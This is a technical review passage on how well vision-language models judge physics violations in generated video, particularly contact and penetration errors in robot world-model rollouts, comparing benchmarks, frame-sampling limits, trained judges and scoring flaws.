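1. The judge watches 200 generated videos and describes the physics errors it finds, in its own words.
2. A language model groups these descriptions into a short list of criteria.
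3. The judge scores every video on each criterion, and a simple statistical model learns to predict human ratings from those scores.
4. The language model drops, merges or rewrites criteria that don't help with the prediction. The judge then scores the videos again, and the process repeats until no change improves the result.

The researchers compared each list with a fixed one based on four areas of physics, such as mechanics. On 100 new videos, all 16 judges agreed better with people when using their own list, and the average rank correlation rose from 0.239 to 0.315. The best judge, Gemini 3 Flash with reasoning turned on, rose from 0.346 to 0.484.

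That doesn't quite show that every judge needs its own list. Cao and colleagues did not try one judge's list on another, and the fixed list was a weak baseline because most of the errors in these videos fell under mechanics. The judges' own descriptions account for less than half of the gain. With the list from step 2, the average was 0.274, and four of the 16 judges did worse than with the fixed list. The rest of the gain came from step 4, in which the language model could see the human ratings. A single list that had gone through the same process might do as well for all the judges.

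Fifteen of the judges' 16 final lists included something about momentum, but only five mentioned that solid objects can't pass through each other. A longer list did not guarantee closer agreement with human ratings. Gemini 3 Flash and GLM-4.6V, both with reasoning turned on, each produced a list covering 18 physical concepts, but their correlations with human ratings were 0.484 and 0.163. Judges that generally gave high error scores agreed with people about as well as those that gave low ones, which again shows that response bias and sensitivity are separate.

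### When a model writes its own expectations

Before it sees the video, a judge can also receive a description of what should happen. In *PhyMetric*, Meng, Cai and colleagues (2026) had a language model write a description for each of 1,115 scenes that covers the relevant law, the expected sequence of events and common errors. The description for an apple falling from a branch, for example, says that the apple should speed up until it hits the ground. The judge then answers eight yes/no questions about the scene.

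If the same model writes the description and judges the video, its judgment may just agree with its own description. To test for this, Meng and colleagues combined three judges with descriptions by four models, using 100 scenes. The table shows how closely the resulting scores matched those from human answers to the same questions.

| Description written by | Qwen3.5-9B as judge | Qwen2.5-VL as judge | GPT-5.4 as judge |
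|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0.165 | 0.015 or 0.215 | 0.216 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.201 | 0.104 | 0.250 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 0.209 | 0.156 | 0.283 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (8B version) | 0.251 | 0.194 | 0.270 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.248 | 0.158 | 0.293 |

(The paper gives two different values for Qwen2.5-VL without a description, so its gain is unclear.)

Neither Qwen model did best with its own description, and GPT-5.4, which wrote none of them, improved with all four. Both results are evidence against the idea that models simply agree with their own descriptions. But all the correlations are low, and with so few scenes, the differences based on who wrote the description could be due to chance.

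The scoring is also circular in another way, because the official answers describe what a correct video would show, whatever the generated video contains. In one clip, the apple hovered below the branch. When asked whether it sped up, the judge correctly answered no, but the generator lost a point because the official answer was yes. This is a reasonable way to score generators, but a judge that ignored the video and answered from the description could get every question right. Higher accuracy is therefore not evidence of a better judge, and a description could raise accuracy by drawing the judge's attention away from the video.

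The same design undermines the study's most striking result, that accuracy fell to around 50% when one general question about plausibility replaced the eight specific ones. In each scene, four of the official answers are yes and four are no, so a judge that answers the general question the same way all eight times will always get half of them right. Agreement with people is a fairer test. Without a description, specific questions raised GPT-5.4's correlation with people's judgments from 0.121 to 0.216 but lowered Qwen3.5-9B's from 0.192 to 0.165.

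## Brief events and the frames a model sees

Even a well-worded question doesn't help if the frames that reach the judge don't show the violation. Suppose a gripper finger passes through the side of a cup for 0.2 seconds, and the VLM takes two frames per second. The samples are half a second apart, so the chance that one of them falls within those 0.2 seconds is 0.2/0.5, or 40%. Six times out of ten, the model gets a frame from before the penetration and one from after it, and both look normal. For an event that lasts d seconds and a rate of f frames per second, the chance of getting at least one frame of it is

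$$P = \min(1,\; d f)$$

One frame may not be enough. In a single image, a finger inside the cup can look like a finger in front of it, and the judge may need a second frame to tell the difference. For the 0.2-second penetration, the chances are:

| Frames per second | At least one frame | At least two frames |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 0% |
| 2 | 40% | 0% |
| 4 | 80% | 0% |
| 8 | 100% | 60% |
| 24 | 100% | 100% |

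Many judges also limit the number of frames, which lowers the frame rate for longer videos. With a limit of 32 evenly spaced frames, a judge receives only 1.6 frames per second from a 20-second video, even if the user requests a higher rate.

Small movements are also easy to lose after sampling, because most VLMs encode each frame separately. If each visual token covers 32 × 32 pixels and a cup slides four pixels before the gripper arrives, most of the tokens that showed the cup will still show it, almost unchanged. A higher frame rate makes this worse in one respect, because objects move less between frames.

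### Damaging real recordings on purpose

*EGO2ACT* (Irawan, Parlambang et al., 2026) measured which kinds of error a judge overlooks. Its benchmark prompts video generators to show a hand completing a household task, such as packing a toothbrush into a travel case. The judge, which uses Gemini 3.7 Flash, divides the task into steps and checks the physics of each step with up to four questions: whether objects persist, whether the movement has a valid cause, whether the contact is plausible and whether the result is stable. It stops at the first failure.

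The researchers took 30 recordings of people doing a task correctly, all of which had received full marks for physics. They made three damaged versions of each, centring the damage on the most active three seconds.

| Damage | Caught | Average change in physics score (out of 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Ghost: for two seconds, each frame is blended with the one from three seconds earlier, so objects appear twice | 55% | -29.8 |
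| Swap: two neighbouring 1.5-second segments change places | 10% | -2.6 |
| Teleport: 1.5 seconds are missing, so objects jump | 7% | -2.9 |

These percentages correspond to 16, 3 and 2 of the 29 recordings that the judge could score. The judge took no points off the undamaged copies, so the detections are unlikely to be random.

The physics check uses 24 evenly spaced frames. The median successful recording in the benchmark lasts 20.4 seconds, so its frames are almost 0.9 seconds apart. At that spacing, a two-second ghost appears in two or three frames, any of which can reveal it. After a cut, every frame still looks normal, and the only sign is that objects move further than usual between two frames, which also happens when a hand moves fast.

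The judge can examine part of a video more closely, but it examined the damaged part this way in only 7% of the teleports and 13% of the swaps. It caught 10 of the 13 ghosts it examined closely, but only about 6 of the other 16. The closer look may have helped, or the judge may have looked closely because it had already detected something.

The gap between 55% and 7–10% is too large to be due to chance, even with so few recordings. But a half-transparent double is more conspicuous than many of the errors that generators make. A judge could also interpret a sudden jump as an ordinary edit, and some of the cuts may have removed little besides camera movement. The exact detection rates therefore may not apply to a generated clip in which one cup jumps while the rest of the scene continues smoothly.

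### A good ranking from a poor detector

The same judge ranked six video generators almost exactly as people did. Its Spearman correlation with the human ranking was 0.94, where

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

Here n is the number of generators and d is the difference between a generator's two ranks. The judge swapped only two neighbours, so the sum of d² is 2 and ρ is 1 - 12/210, or 0.94.

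A judge can rank generators correctly and still miss most violations. Suppose generator A breaks physics in 60% of its clips and generator B in 30%, and a judge catches a quarter of the violations without raising false alarms. Out of 400 clips from each, it flags 60 of A's and 30 of B's, which puts them in the right order. But it passes 180 of A's 240 violating clips. The ranking is right because the judge catches the same share of both generators' violations. If B's violations were much longer and easier to see than A's, the judge could flag more of B's clips and rank B as worse.

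The 0.94 is also less impressive than it looks. It comes from a score that combines physics with task completion, and one of the six generators was so far behind the others that almost any judge would have put it last. The middle of the ranking was also unstable. Wan 2.7 came fifth on the 25 tasks that people rated, but third when the judge scored all 110.

On individual videos, the judge's physics scores correlated at 0.55 with people's and were about 24 points too high on average. They also varied by about 16 points from run to run. Irawan and colleagues recommend the judge for comparing models and for screening large numbers of rollouts, but not for verdicts on single clips. But screening rollouts requires a verdict on each one, so their evidence supports using the judge only to compare models.

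### More frames or better-chosen frames

Raising the frame rate is an obvious remedy. Ma and colleagues tried this on their 800 generated clips and measured how closely two models' scores correlated with human scores.

| Frames per second | GPT-5.5, physics and instructions together | GPT-5.5, physics | Qwen3.5-9B, physics |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.620 | 0.483 | 0.316 |
| 4 | 0.618 | 0.489 | 0.379 |
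| 8 | 0.620 | 0.483 | 0.379 |

Qwen3.5-9B improved when the sampling rate rose from two to four frames per second, but GPT-5.5 did no better at eight than at two. Extra frames may still help with brief violations, but this test could miss the benefit. A single score for a whole clip probably depends mostly on conspicuous errors, which tend to last long enough to show up at two frames per second. The study's standard setup is also limited to 32 frames. If that limit applied here, any clip longer than eight seconds would have supplied the same number of frames at four and eight frames per second.

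Yang and colleagues kept the number of frames at 16 and changed which ones the model received. Their software outlines the two objects that might collide, reconstructs them in 3D and looks for penetrations, moments when one object seems to enter the other. Gemini 4 Argon then gets close-ups of those moments and the frames around them, along with full views from other parts of the video. Its AUROC for penetration rose from 0.781 with evenly spaced frames to 0.894 with the selected ones.

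The two experiments used different models, questions and measures, so they don't directly compare using more frames with choosing better ones. But choosing better frames could matter more, because a higher frame rate doesn't increase the average share of frames that show a brief event. A 0.2-second penetration takes up 2% of a ten-second clip, so on average it appears in 2% of evenly spaced frames, which is 0.4 of 20 frames at two per second or 1.6 of 80 frames at eight per second. The higher rate makes it more likely that at least one frame shows the penetration, but the model still has to find one or two frames among about 78 normal ones. With good selection, several of the 16 frames can show the penetration or the moments around it.

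Timing may not explain the whole gain, because the selected frames are also enlarged. A finger that overlaps a cup by a few pixels might occupy part of one token in the full view and several tokens in a close-up. Testing close-ups of evenly spaced frames would separate the effect of timing from that of enlargement. Using selected frames may also increase false alarms. At the thresholds the researchers chose, the version with selected frames flagged 10.0% of real demonstrations for penetration, compared with 3.8% for Gemini with evenly spaced frames.

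Selecting frames also requires some idea of what to look for. Geometry works for penetration because the two objects must be close together. A cup can vanish with nothing near it, so the software would have to pick those frames another way, such as by tracking every object. If the software misses the event, the judge may not receive the frames that show it.

### Saying what went wrong and when

A judge is more useful if it can identify both the error and when it happens, because a person can then check that moment instead of the whole clip. On robot clips, Gemini 4 Argon placed between 20% and 44% of violations within five frames of the human mark, depending on the type of violation. Yang and colleagues' full system placed 47% to 60% that close. Their clips average about 110 frames, so the 16 frames Gemini was given from each clip were roughly seven frames apart. Always choosing the first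 of those frames after the violation began would usually have put Gemini within five frames of the mark, so the gaps between frames explain only some of its misses.

*SPOTLIGHT* (Chinchure, Ravi and colleagues, 2025) tests the same ability on general videos. The researchers generated 600 clips with Veo 3, Seedance and LTX-2, and human annotators marked 1,604 errors, giving each a start time, an end time and a description. The model being tested has to produce the same kind of list. A reported error counts as a match if at least 70% of its duration lies within the marked time and a language model scores the similarity of the two descriptions at 7 out of 10 or higher. The table shows the percentage of marked errors that each method matched.

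| | Description alone | Description and time |
|---|---|---|
| People | 34.4 | 26.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 26.7 | 12.6 |
| Qwen3-VL 8B | 23.3 | 8.0 |
| The same, in two-second windows at twice the frame rate | 24.6 | 10.0 |
| The same, with a separate call for each type of error | 30.6 | 13.3 |

Gemini was not far behind people at describing errors, but it was much worse at identifying when they occurred. When people described an error correctly, they also got the time right in roughly three-quarters of cases, compared with about half for Gemini. The low human scores show that people notice different errors in the same clip, so a report that matches none of the annotations may still be correct.

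The average error in these clips lasts 2.49 seconds, or about five frames at the two frames per second most tests used. Most of the misses therefore can't be due to errors falling between sampled frames. Doubling the frame rate also helped Qwen3-VL less than asking about each type of error separately did.

### Searching for a better procedure

Newer models do somewhat better on this task. In *Optimising VLM Harnesses to Localise Errors in Generated Videos* (November 2026), Yadav, Kurian and colleagues gave several models a simple prompt and measured F1, which penalises both missed errors and unmatched reports. GLM 5.3 Flash scored 0.200 and MiniMax M3.1 Flash 0.187, compared with 0.167 for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

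A larger improvement came from changing the harness, the program that chooses the frames, calls the VLM and other tools, and combines the answers. A language model wrote 144 harnesses, tested them on labelled clips, and revised and merged the best ones. With the small VLM Qwen3.5-9B, F1 rose from 0.141 for a simple prompt to 0.234. It reached 0.340 when Qwen3.5-9B also wrote the harnesses, with more room for reasoning and more training clips. Because the VLM itself did not change, much of its earlier weakness came from how people were using it.

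One of the resulting harnesses scans the clip in short windows, uses tools that measure motion and changes in appearance to find up to five suspicious moments, and has the VLM check those at eight frames per second. This resembles Yang and colleagues' frame selection, but it isn't limited to one type of violation. The harnesses built with 50 training clips averaged 21 VLM calls and 90 seconds per clip, compared with one call and nine seconds for the simple prompt. That speed is acceptable for filtering training data but much too slow for stopping a robot.

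The researchers also report how many errors of each type two of their harnesses found. The table combines their two test sets.

| Type of error | Marked errors | Found, harness by DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Found, harness by Qwen3.5-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical violation, such as a floating object | 125 | 32% | 62% |
| Departure from the prompt | 245 | 29% | 57% |
| Unnatural motion, including objects that pass through each other | 100 | 21% | 42% |
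| Anatomy or body pose | 112 | 18% | 37% |
| Something appears or disappears | 128 | 16% | 34% |
| Logical inconsistency | 75 | 15% | 37% |
| All | 785 | 23% | 47% |

Both harnesses did best on physical violations and departures from the prompt, which Chinchure and colleagues found to last longest. They did worse on the three types that tend to be shorter: motion, anatomy, and appearance or disappearance. This fits the idea that brief errors are harder to catch, but the scoring also favours long errors, because a badly timed report is more likely to fall inside one. Logical inconsistencies were also hard to find, even though they last relatively long.

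These percentages are also generous because Yadav and colleagues average the scores for time and description and accept a match at 0.7. A report that lies entirely within the marked time therefore needs a description similarity of only 4 out of 10. The harness written by DeepSeek benefits from the timing rule by cutting the segments it reports to 0.6 seconds or less. These short segments can identify a moment within an error, but they don't show when the error begins and ends.

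Spotlight's own score has a more serious flaw, because it doesn't penalise unmatched reports. When the researchers searched for a harness that maximised this score, they found one that made 1,351 reports per clip. It matched 84% of the errors, but only 0.2% of its reports were correct.

Even the harnesses selected for F1 were useless for deciding whether a clip contained an error. On 400 real clips from Impossible Videos, they flagged 99.5%, compared with 99.0% for the simple prompt. Almost every clip used to develop the harnesses contained errors, so an empty list would rarely have improved their scores. The researchers then repeated the search with 50 impossible clips and 12 real ones, and allowed an empty answer. The new harnesses flagged 7.5% of the real clips and correctly described the impossible event in 49% of the impossible clips. Fine-tuning the VLM on more clips raised the share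 of correct descriptions to 62% but doubled the false alarms to 15%.

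## Contact and penetration in generated robot video

Some of the brief errors that judges miss matter a great deal for robots. Contact means that two surfaces touch, while penetration means that two solid objects occupy some of the same space, which breaks the rule of solidity. When a gripper closes on a cup, a few millimetres can be the difference between a gap and contact, or between contact and penetration.

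A single camera is bad at measuring such distances because it records the direction of each point but not how far away it is. If a gripper touches a cup one metre from the camera, it might appear 100 pixels wide. If it stops five centimetres short, directly in front of the cup, it still covers the cup in the image and appears about 105 pixels wide. Penetration is also ambiguous, because a finger that sinks into the side of a cup disappears from view much as it would if it moved behind the cup.

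Shadows help in judging whether the gripper is touching the cup, and so does watching whether the cup moves with the gripper. But the robot often blocks the view at the moment of contact. Yang and colleagues found that the hand hid at least half of the object's outline at some point in 30% of 802 robot clips.

### What an unnoticed false contact costs

World models appeal to robotics developers because testing real robots is slow. *GigaWorld-1* cites a project in which 2,500 real rollouts took 100 hours of human work. *RoboWorld* runs the test inside a world model instead. The robot's control policy receives a generated frame and chooses an action, the world model generates what happens next, and the cycle repeats. Running eight policies this way for a total of 4,186 rollouts took about 100 hours on one type of Nvidia chip.

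False contacts can make the worse policy score higher in such a test. Suppose policy A grasps a cup in 60 of 100 real attempts and policy B in 50. Among the failures, B closes its gripper a centimetre short of the cup 30 times and A does so 6 times. If the world model lets the cup jump into the gripper in half of these near misses, B appears to succeed 65 times and A 63. A judge that accepts the false contacts will rank B first.

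Planning makes the problem worse because the planner selects rollouts that seem to succeed. If eight candidate actions would all fail in reality, and each has an independent 10% chance of a false grasp in the generated video, there is a 57% chance that at least one looks successful, in which case the robot will carry out an action that fails.

### How well VLMs detect these errors

RP-Bench, which Yang and colleagues released in November 2026, contains 761 generated clips and 130 real recordings. They took the first frame and a written instruction from each of 239 tasks in 12 robot datasets and gave them to five video generators, three of them built for robotics. Two annotators checked every generated clip for five types of violation.

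Before discussing their disagreements, the two annotators gave the same label to between 85.7% and 94.6% of the clips, depending on the type. Cohen's kappa was highest for object persistence (0.86) and lowest for solidity (0.67). One annotator marked a penetration in 152 clips and the other in 197, but only 130 clips were marked by both. The annotators could step through each clip frame by frame and still often disagreed about penetration, so no judge could match both of them on every clip.

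The researchers gave three VLMs 16 evenly spaced frames from each clip and asked a separate question about each type of violation. They also tested their own system, RoboProbe, which combines VLMs with measurements. The table shows the AUROC for each.

| Violation | Gemini 4 Argon | Claude Sonnet 5.5 | Gemini 3.8 Flash | RoboProbe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contact: an object moves before anything touches it | 0.800 | 0.744 | 0.728 | 0.889 |
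| Persistence: an object appears, vanishes or is duplicated | 0.919 | 0.911 | 0.829 | 0.957 |
| Solidity: one solid object penetrates another | 0.781 | 0.683 | 0.654 | 0.894 |
| Robot deformation: a rigid part of the robot changes shape | 0.795 | 0.770 | 0.757 | 0.851 |
| Object deformation: the handled object changes shape or appearance | 0.843 | 0.735 | 0.764 | 0.881 |
| Average | 0.828 | 0.769 | 0.746 | 0.894 |

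All three VLMs did best on persistence. Claude Sonnet 5.5 nearly matched Gemini 4 Argon there but was far behind on solidity. An extra cup can stay visible for many frames, while a penetration may be brief and cover only a few pixels. The persistence question asked only about objects that appear or are duplicated, because objects rarely vanished in the clips used for development, so Gemini's score of 0.919 doesn't show that it would report a missing cup.

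A filter with an AUROC of 0.8 can still miss many violations. If the scores follow bell curves, a judge with Gemini's AUROC on contact would catch about 46% of violations at a threshold that wrongly flags 10% of the clips without violations. With Gemini's AUROC on penetration, it would catch about 43%.

These figures also mix real footage with the output of five generators of very different quality. Milkey and colleagues showed that such a mixture can inflate a judge's score. Gemini's AUROC on contact falls to 0.780 without the real recordings. When each generator's clips are scored separately, its AUROC averages only 0.73 on both contact and penetration, so its score for filtering a single generator's output is likely to be closer to 0.73 than 0.80. RoboProbe's scores drop much less, averaging about 0.87 on contact and 0.86 on penetration within each generator.

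### Measuring first and asking second

RoboProbe uses software to find the objects and moments that matter, then asks a VLM a narrow question about them. Its contact check works as follows:

1. One program outlines the object that the robot handles. Another follows 60 points on that outline, corrects for camera movement, and marks the frames in which the object moves.
2. A third program outlines the gripper. The system then picks up to 12 frames in which the gripper and the object are closest together in the image.
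3. For each of these frames, a small VLM, Qwen3-VL-8B, receives close-ups of that frame and the two before it. It gives a probability that the gripper is touching the object and a probability that the contact is unclear.
4. The system discards any frame that is not followed by movement of the object within 36 frames. It scores the rest by adding the probability of contact to half the probability that contact is unclear, and it keeps the highest score, S.
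5. Gemini 4 Argon separately receives 16 frames from the whole clip and estimates the probability, a, that something moves without plausible contact.

The final violation score combines the two results:

$$V = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[\rho(a) + 1 - \rho(S)\right]$$

Here ρ is a percentile rank among all the clips, from 0 to 1. If a clip ranks at 0.8 for Gemini's suspicion score and at 0.3 for evidence of contact, V is 0.75.

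The fourth step may miss movement that begins before contact. In the clip described at the start of the report, a cup slides towards the gripper, which then grasps and lifts it, so the cup also moves after a plausible contact. If the system accepts any movement after contact, and not just the start of movement, S will be high and only Gemini's estimate can reveal the early slide.

The two halves of the check, tracking and Gemini, seem to make different mistakes. Tracking produced a usable score for 583 of the 884 labelled videos. On those videos, tracking alone had an AUROC of 0.803, Gemini alone had 0.762, and the two combined had 0.883. In many of the other videos, the target object vanished or the robot never moved it, so tracking had nothing to measure and the ranking depended on Gemini's estimate alone.

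The solidity check is the frame-selection method from the previous section. It works in five steps:

1. Gemini 3.8 Flash looks at six frames and identifies the object that the robot moves and any stationary object that it approaches or enters, such as a bin.
2. A program reconstructs both objects as clouds of 3D points at the same scale.
3. The system fits simple surfaces to the stationary object, such as a cylinder for a cup or flat sides for a box. Gemini 3.8 Flash identifies surfaces that are really openings, such as the top of a bin, and the system removes them. This leaves edges that an object has to clear to get inside.
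4. The system looks for frames in which the moving object seems to be on both sides of a solid surface without having cleared an edge. It makes a similar comparison between the robot's hand and the object it is handling.
5. Gemini 4 Argon examines the selected frames and estimates the probability of a penetration, which is the final score.

For the fourth step, the system calculates what share of the moving object's points lies on each side of the surface:

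$$f^{\pm} = \frac{\left|\{x \in X : \pm d(x) > \tau\ell\}\right|}{|X|}$$

X is the set of points, d(x) is a point's distance from the surface (positive on one side and negative on the other), ℓ is the height of the stationary object, and τ is 0.1. For a bin 20 centimetres tall, the system ignores points within two centimetres of the wall because the reconstruction is too imprecise there. If 60% of a toy's points are further out than that and 15% are further in, both shares exceed the 10% minimum. The system treats the frames as suspicious if this happens in three reconstructed frames in a row.

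A transparent wall doesn't hide what is behind it, so the system compares depths there. For opaque walls, it can check whether the wall gradually hides an object that has not cleared the edge.

An AI agent also inspects the outlines and can correct them, for example when the software has tracked the wrong object. The agent raised RoboProbe's average AUROC only from 0.892 to 0.894, but in the 52 videos with repaired outlines, the AUROC for contact rose from 0.791 to 0.923.

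### How far to trust the measurements

RoboProbe wrongly flagged between 8.4% and 17.7% of the real recordings, depending on the type of violation. For contact, the rate was 17.7%, about twice Gemini's 8.5%. For persistence, it was 12.3%, compared with Gemini's 0.8%. A clip that has to pass all five checks can be wrongly flagged by any of them. About 48% of the real recordings would get at least one flag if the false alarms were independent, and about 18% would if the false alarms overlapped as much as possible.

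The false-alarm rate for penetration appears to be higher on generated clips than on real ones. The published rates imply that RoboProbe flagged about 284 of the 754 labelled generated clips. It caught 92% of the 154 clips in which the annotators marked a penetration, so about half of its flags were false alarms by their standard. These false alarms make up roughly 24% of the generated clips without a marked penetration. Some of these flags may be correct, since the annotators often disagreed with each other.

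Yang and colleagues also chose the thresholds on the same clips they used for testing, which tends to make the results look slightly too good. For each check, they took the threshold with the largest difference between the hit rate and the false-alarm rate. When they left out one generator's clips while choosing the thresholds and then applied the thresholds to those clips, the share of flagged clips changed by at most 6.2 percentage points. The AUROCs in the table aren't affected because they don't depend on a chosen threshold.

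MiraBench provides an outside test. It consists of first-person clips of humanoid robots, which other annotators graded for physical consistency. RoboProbe's lead over Gemini was smaller there:

| MiraBench item | Clips | Clips with violations | RoboProbe | Gemini 4 Argon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contact | 80 | 8 | 0.763 | 0.748 |
| Penetration | 70 | 27 | 0.787 | 0.736 |
| Change of colour | 139 | 69 | 0.788 | 0.780 |

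The first row covers only eight contact violations, too few to show much about which method is better. The lead on penetration could also be luck. Both methods scored lower on MiraBench than on RP-Bench for all three types, even though the researchers left out minor contact and solidity violations, which should have made those two tests easier. These results are a reason to expect less from either method on unfamiliar robots and generators, but they don't refute RoboProbe's advantage.

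The five checks are also too slow for a robot that has to choose its next action within seconds. Together they take roughly six or seven minutes of GPU time per clip, plus several calls to commercial VLMs.

### Training a judge on robot video

Fine-tuning a VLM on human scores is simpler than building a measuring system for each type of violation. To see how much room for improvement there was, Ma and colleagues first compared existing judges on RoboJudge-Bench, their set of 800 generated clips. The table shows the correlation with human scores for some of these judges and for a small model, Qwen3.5-9B, before and after training.

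| Judge | Physics | Following the instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 0.611 | 0.709 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0.594 | 0.535 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.505 | 0.655 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.489 | 0.733 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.379 | 0.461 |
| The same, trained on scored examples | 0.624 | 0.766 |
| The same, with reinforcement learning as well (RoboJudge-9B) | 0.645 | 0.775 |

Ma and colleagues conclude that physics is harder to judge than task completion, because the best existing scores are 0.611 for physics and 0.733 for task completion. Those two scores come from different models. Most models did score lower on physics, but Gemini 3.5 Flash scored higher on it, and two Qwen models scored about the same on both. GPT-5.5 has the largest gap in the table: it can often tell that a cup ended up in the right place, but is much less reliable at judging whether the cup got there in a physically possible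 way.

The training set contained 12,351 clips, including 831 real demonstrations that automatically received full marks. For the generated clips, three commercial VLMs proposed scores, and people reviewed and corrected the average. This saves work, but reviewers who start from a proposed score may not catch everything the models missed. Qwen3.5-9B first learned from the corrected scores and written reasons. Reinforcement learning then rewarded it only when it matched the corrected score exactly. Most of the improvement came from the first stage.

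RoboJudge-9B scored higher than Gemini 3.7 Flash on physics, but the lead is uncertain because the 95% confidence interval for the difference includes zero (-0.011 to 0.078). Its lead over GPT-5.5 on instructions is more certain, with an interval of 0.010 to 0.078. A 9-billion-parameter model that developers can run themselves is useful even if it only matches a commercial one.

RoboJudge-9B's scores are also better calibrated. Gemini 3.7 Flash gave 65.5% of the clips a lower physics score than people did, and the untrained Qwen3.5-9B gave 73.3% a higher one. RoboJudge-9B scored too high about as often as too low, and it matched the human physics score exactly on 43.4% of clips. Pairs of trained annotators gave the same score 52.9% of the time in their last practice round, which covered both physics and instructions.

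### Does the training transfer?

RoboJudge-9B had an advantage on its own benchmark because its training set included clips from all ten generators in the test. The test used different starting scenes, but the model could have learned which generators tend to make bad videos. When RoboJudge-9B was used to rank the generators, their average physics scores ranged from 2.0 for CogVideo to almost 4.0 for LingBot. With differences that large, recognising the generator could account for part of the correlation of 0.645.

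Results on other benchmarks are much lower. On VideoPhy-2, which is mostly general generated video, training raised the correlation for physics from 0.179 to 0.346. On Physion-Eval, Ma and colleagues measured the hit rate minus the false-alarm rate, which is 0 for guessing and 1 for a perfect judge. Training raised this score from 0.056 to 0.093, which is still nearly useless for detecting violations.

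RP-Bench is a fairer test because it contains robot clips, and four of its five generators also appear in RoboJudge-9B's training data. RoboJudge-9B had an average AUROC of 0.669, with 0.698 on contact and 0.687 on solidity. One reason these AUROCs are low is that the model gives each clip a single physics score. If a robot's arm bends but nothing penetrates anything, a low physics score is correct for the clip overall but counts against the model on solidity. PhyJudge-9B, which scores physical laws separately, did no better on contact or solidity, but it was trained for general video.

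### When a judge passes almost everything

Chu, Zheng and colleagues (2026) trained their own judge in *WorldPhy* and compared it with newer commercial VLMs. They used seven yes/no criteria, six for physics and one for following the instruction. The physics criteria separate penetration from contact. Contact violations include an object rising while the gripper is empty or following the gripper after release. The test set has 200 clips with 1,400 human labels, of which 610 mark a violation.

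The researchers report accuracy and, like Wang and colleagues, an F1 score that rewards passing every video. A judge that passed every video would get an accuracy of 56.4% and an F1 of 72.1. Qwen3.6-27B did barely better, at 57.8% and 72.5. GPT-6 Astra scored higher, at 66.8% and 76.1, but these figures don't show its strong bias toward passing videos. The approximate rates below are calculated from the published scores and the number of violations.

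| Judge | Violations caught | False alarms | d' |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B | 5% | 1% | 0.5 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | 6% | 1.1 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 50% | 13% | 1.1 |
| WorldPhyReward, the trained judge | 57% | 14% | 1.3 |

GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 3.8 Flash are about equally sensitive, but Gemini flags problems more readily. Each VLM answered all seven questions in one response, and asking them one at a time might have produced better results. Claude Opus 5.5 scored only 48.1%, mainly because the researchers' software could not read a quarter of its answers and counted them as wrong.

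The scores for individual criteria also allow estimates of the detection rates for penetration and contact. The test set seems to contain about 72 clips with penetrations, of which GPT-6 Astra detected around 5, Gemini 3.8 Flash 32 and WorldPhyReward 45. Gemini and WorldPhyReward had similar false-alarm rates, about 12%, so training probably improved the detection of penetrations, but it did not clearly help with contact. WorldPhyReward detected about 66% of contact violations and Gemini 55%, with false-alarm rates of 27% and 15%. The resulting d' values are about 1.0 for WorldPhyReward and 1.1 for Gemini.

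Chu and colleagues built WorldPhyReward from the same base model as RoboJudge-9B. It tended to overlook subtle violations during training, so they doubled the weight on the parts of each answer about violations. This raised accuracy from 66.8% to 73.7%. The share of violations caught rose from 28% to 57%, but false alarms also rose, from about 4% to 14%. Sensitivity (d') hardly changed, going from 1.2 to 1.3. The weighting therefore mostly lowered the threshold for reporting a violation, which may still be what a developer wants if misses are worse than false alarms.

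WorldPhy is also an outside test for RoboJudge-9B. RoboJudge-9B's scores correlated at 0.427 with the human physics scores, compared with 0.617 for WorldPhyReward. Chu and colleagues then had people choose between two generated videos of the same task. WorldPhyReward agreed with them on 39 of 50 pairs from the generators it had trained on and 38 of 50 from other generators. RoboJudge-9B agreed on 24 and 28, respectively. Some of its failures may be ties, since it scores in whole numbers.

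WorldPhyReward's results suggest that training can transfer to new generators, but the new clips came from the same 300 tasks as its training data. RoboJudge-9B was tested on new tasks, with new annotators and different definitions of a violation, and its score fell from 0.645 to 0.427. That drop is probably the better guide to how well a judge will work for a developer who didn't train it. Checking a few hundred clips from the developer's own generator and robot by hand would show how far the score drops there.

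The ranking of generators in WorldPhy also depends on the errors of its judge, WorldPhyReward. The judge scored all 13 generators lowest on contact and support. It flagged 15% of Kling 3.0's clips for contact, less than the 27% of physically sound clips it flagged in the test set. Its false-alarm rate therefore varies between sets of clips, and its scores don't measure how often contact violations actually occur.

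### When the judge scores the whole rollout

In practice, developers who test robot policies in a world model often ask for one score that covers the task and the video together. In RoboWorld, GPT-4o scores each rollout from 0 to 5:

| Score | What the rollout shows |
|---|---|
| 5 | The robot completes the task |
| 4 | The robot handles the right object but doesn't finish, or the generated video breaks down during handling |
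| 3 | The video breaks down when the robot first touches the object |
| 2 | The robot approaches the object |
| 1 | The video breaks down during the approach |
| 0 | Anything else |

This scoring method gives a policy credit for what it achieved before the world model failed. For eight policies, the resulting scores had a correlation of 0.989 and a rank correlation of 0.970 with scores from tests on real robots. With a simple success rate, the rank correlation fell to 0.922.

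Each policy's score is an average over about 520 rollouts, which cancels out many of the errors in individual verdicts. As with Irawan and colleagues' judge, ranking the policies well doesn't show that the verdicts on single rollouts are right. It also doesn't rule out the problem in the earlier example, where false contacts helped the policy with more near misses.

Two features of the scoring could make it too generous. GPT-4o scores each half of a rollout separately, and the higher score counts. If it wrongly scored 5% of halves as successes, almost 10% of failed rollouts would count as successes. GPT-4o is also prompted to judge success from two fixed cameras and to use the camera on the robot's wrist only to spot errors in the generated video. When the wrist view also counted towards success, the rank correlation fell to 0.862, because that view contains more generation errors. But the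 fixed cameras are further from the gripper, so a small gap between a finger and a cup is harder to see.

In GigaWorld-1, people score each generated rollout from 0 to 3 by comparing it with what the real robot did. If the outcome matches, a realistic video gets 3 and one with faults such as unrealistic collisions gets 2. If the outcome is wrong, a realistic video gets 1 and an unrealistic one gets 0. The fine-tuned VLM that agreed with people on 87.8% of rollouts was trained to score on this scale.

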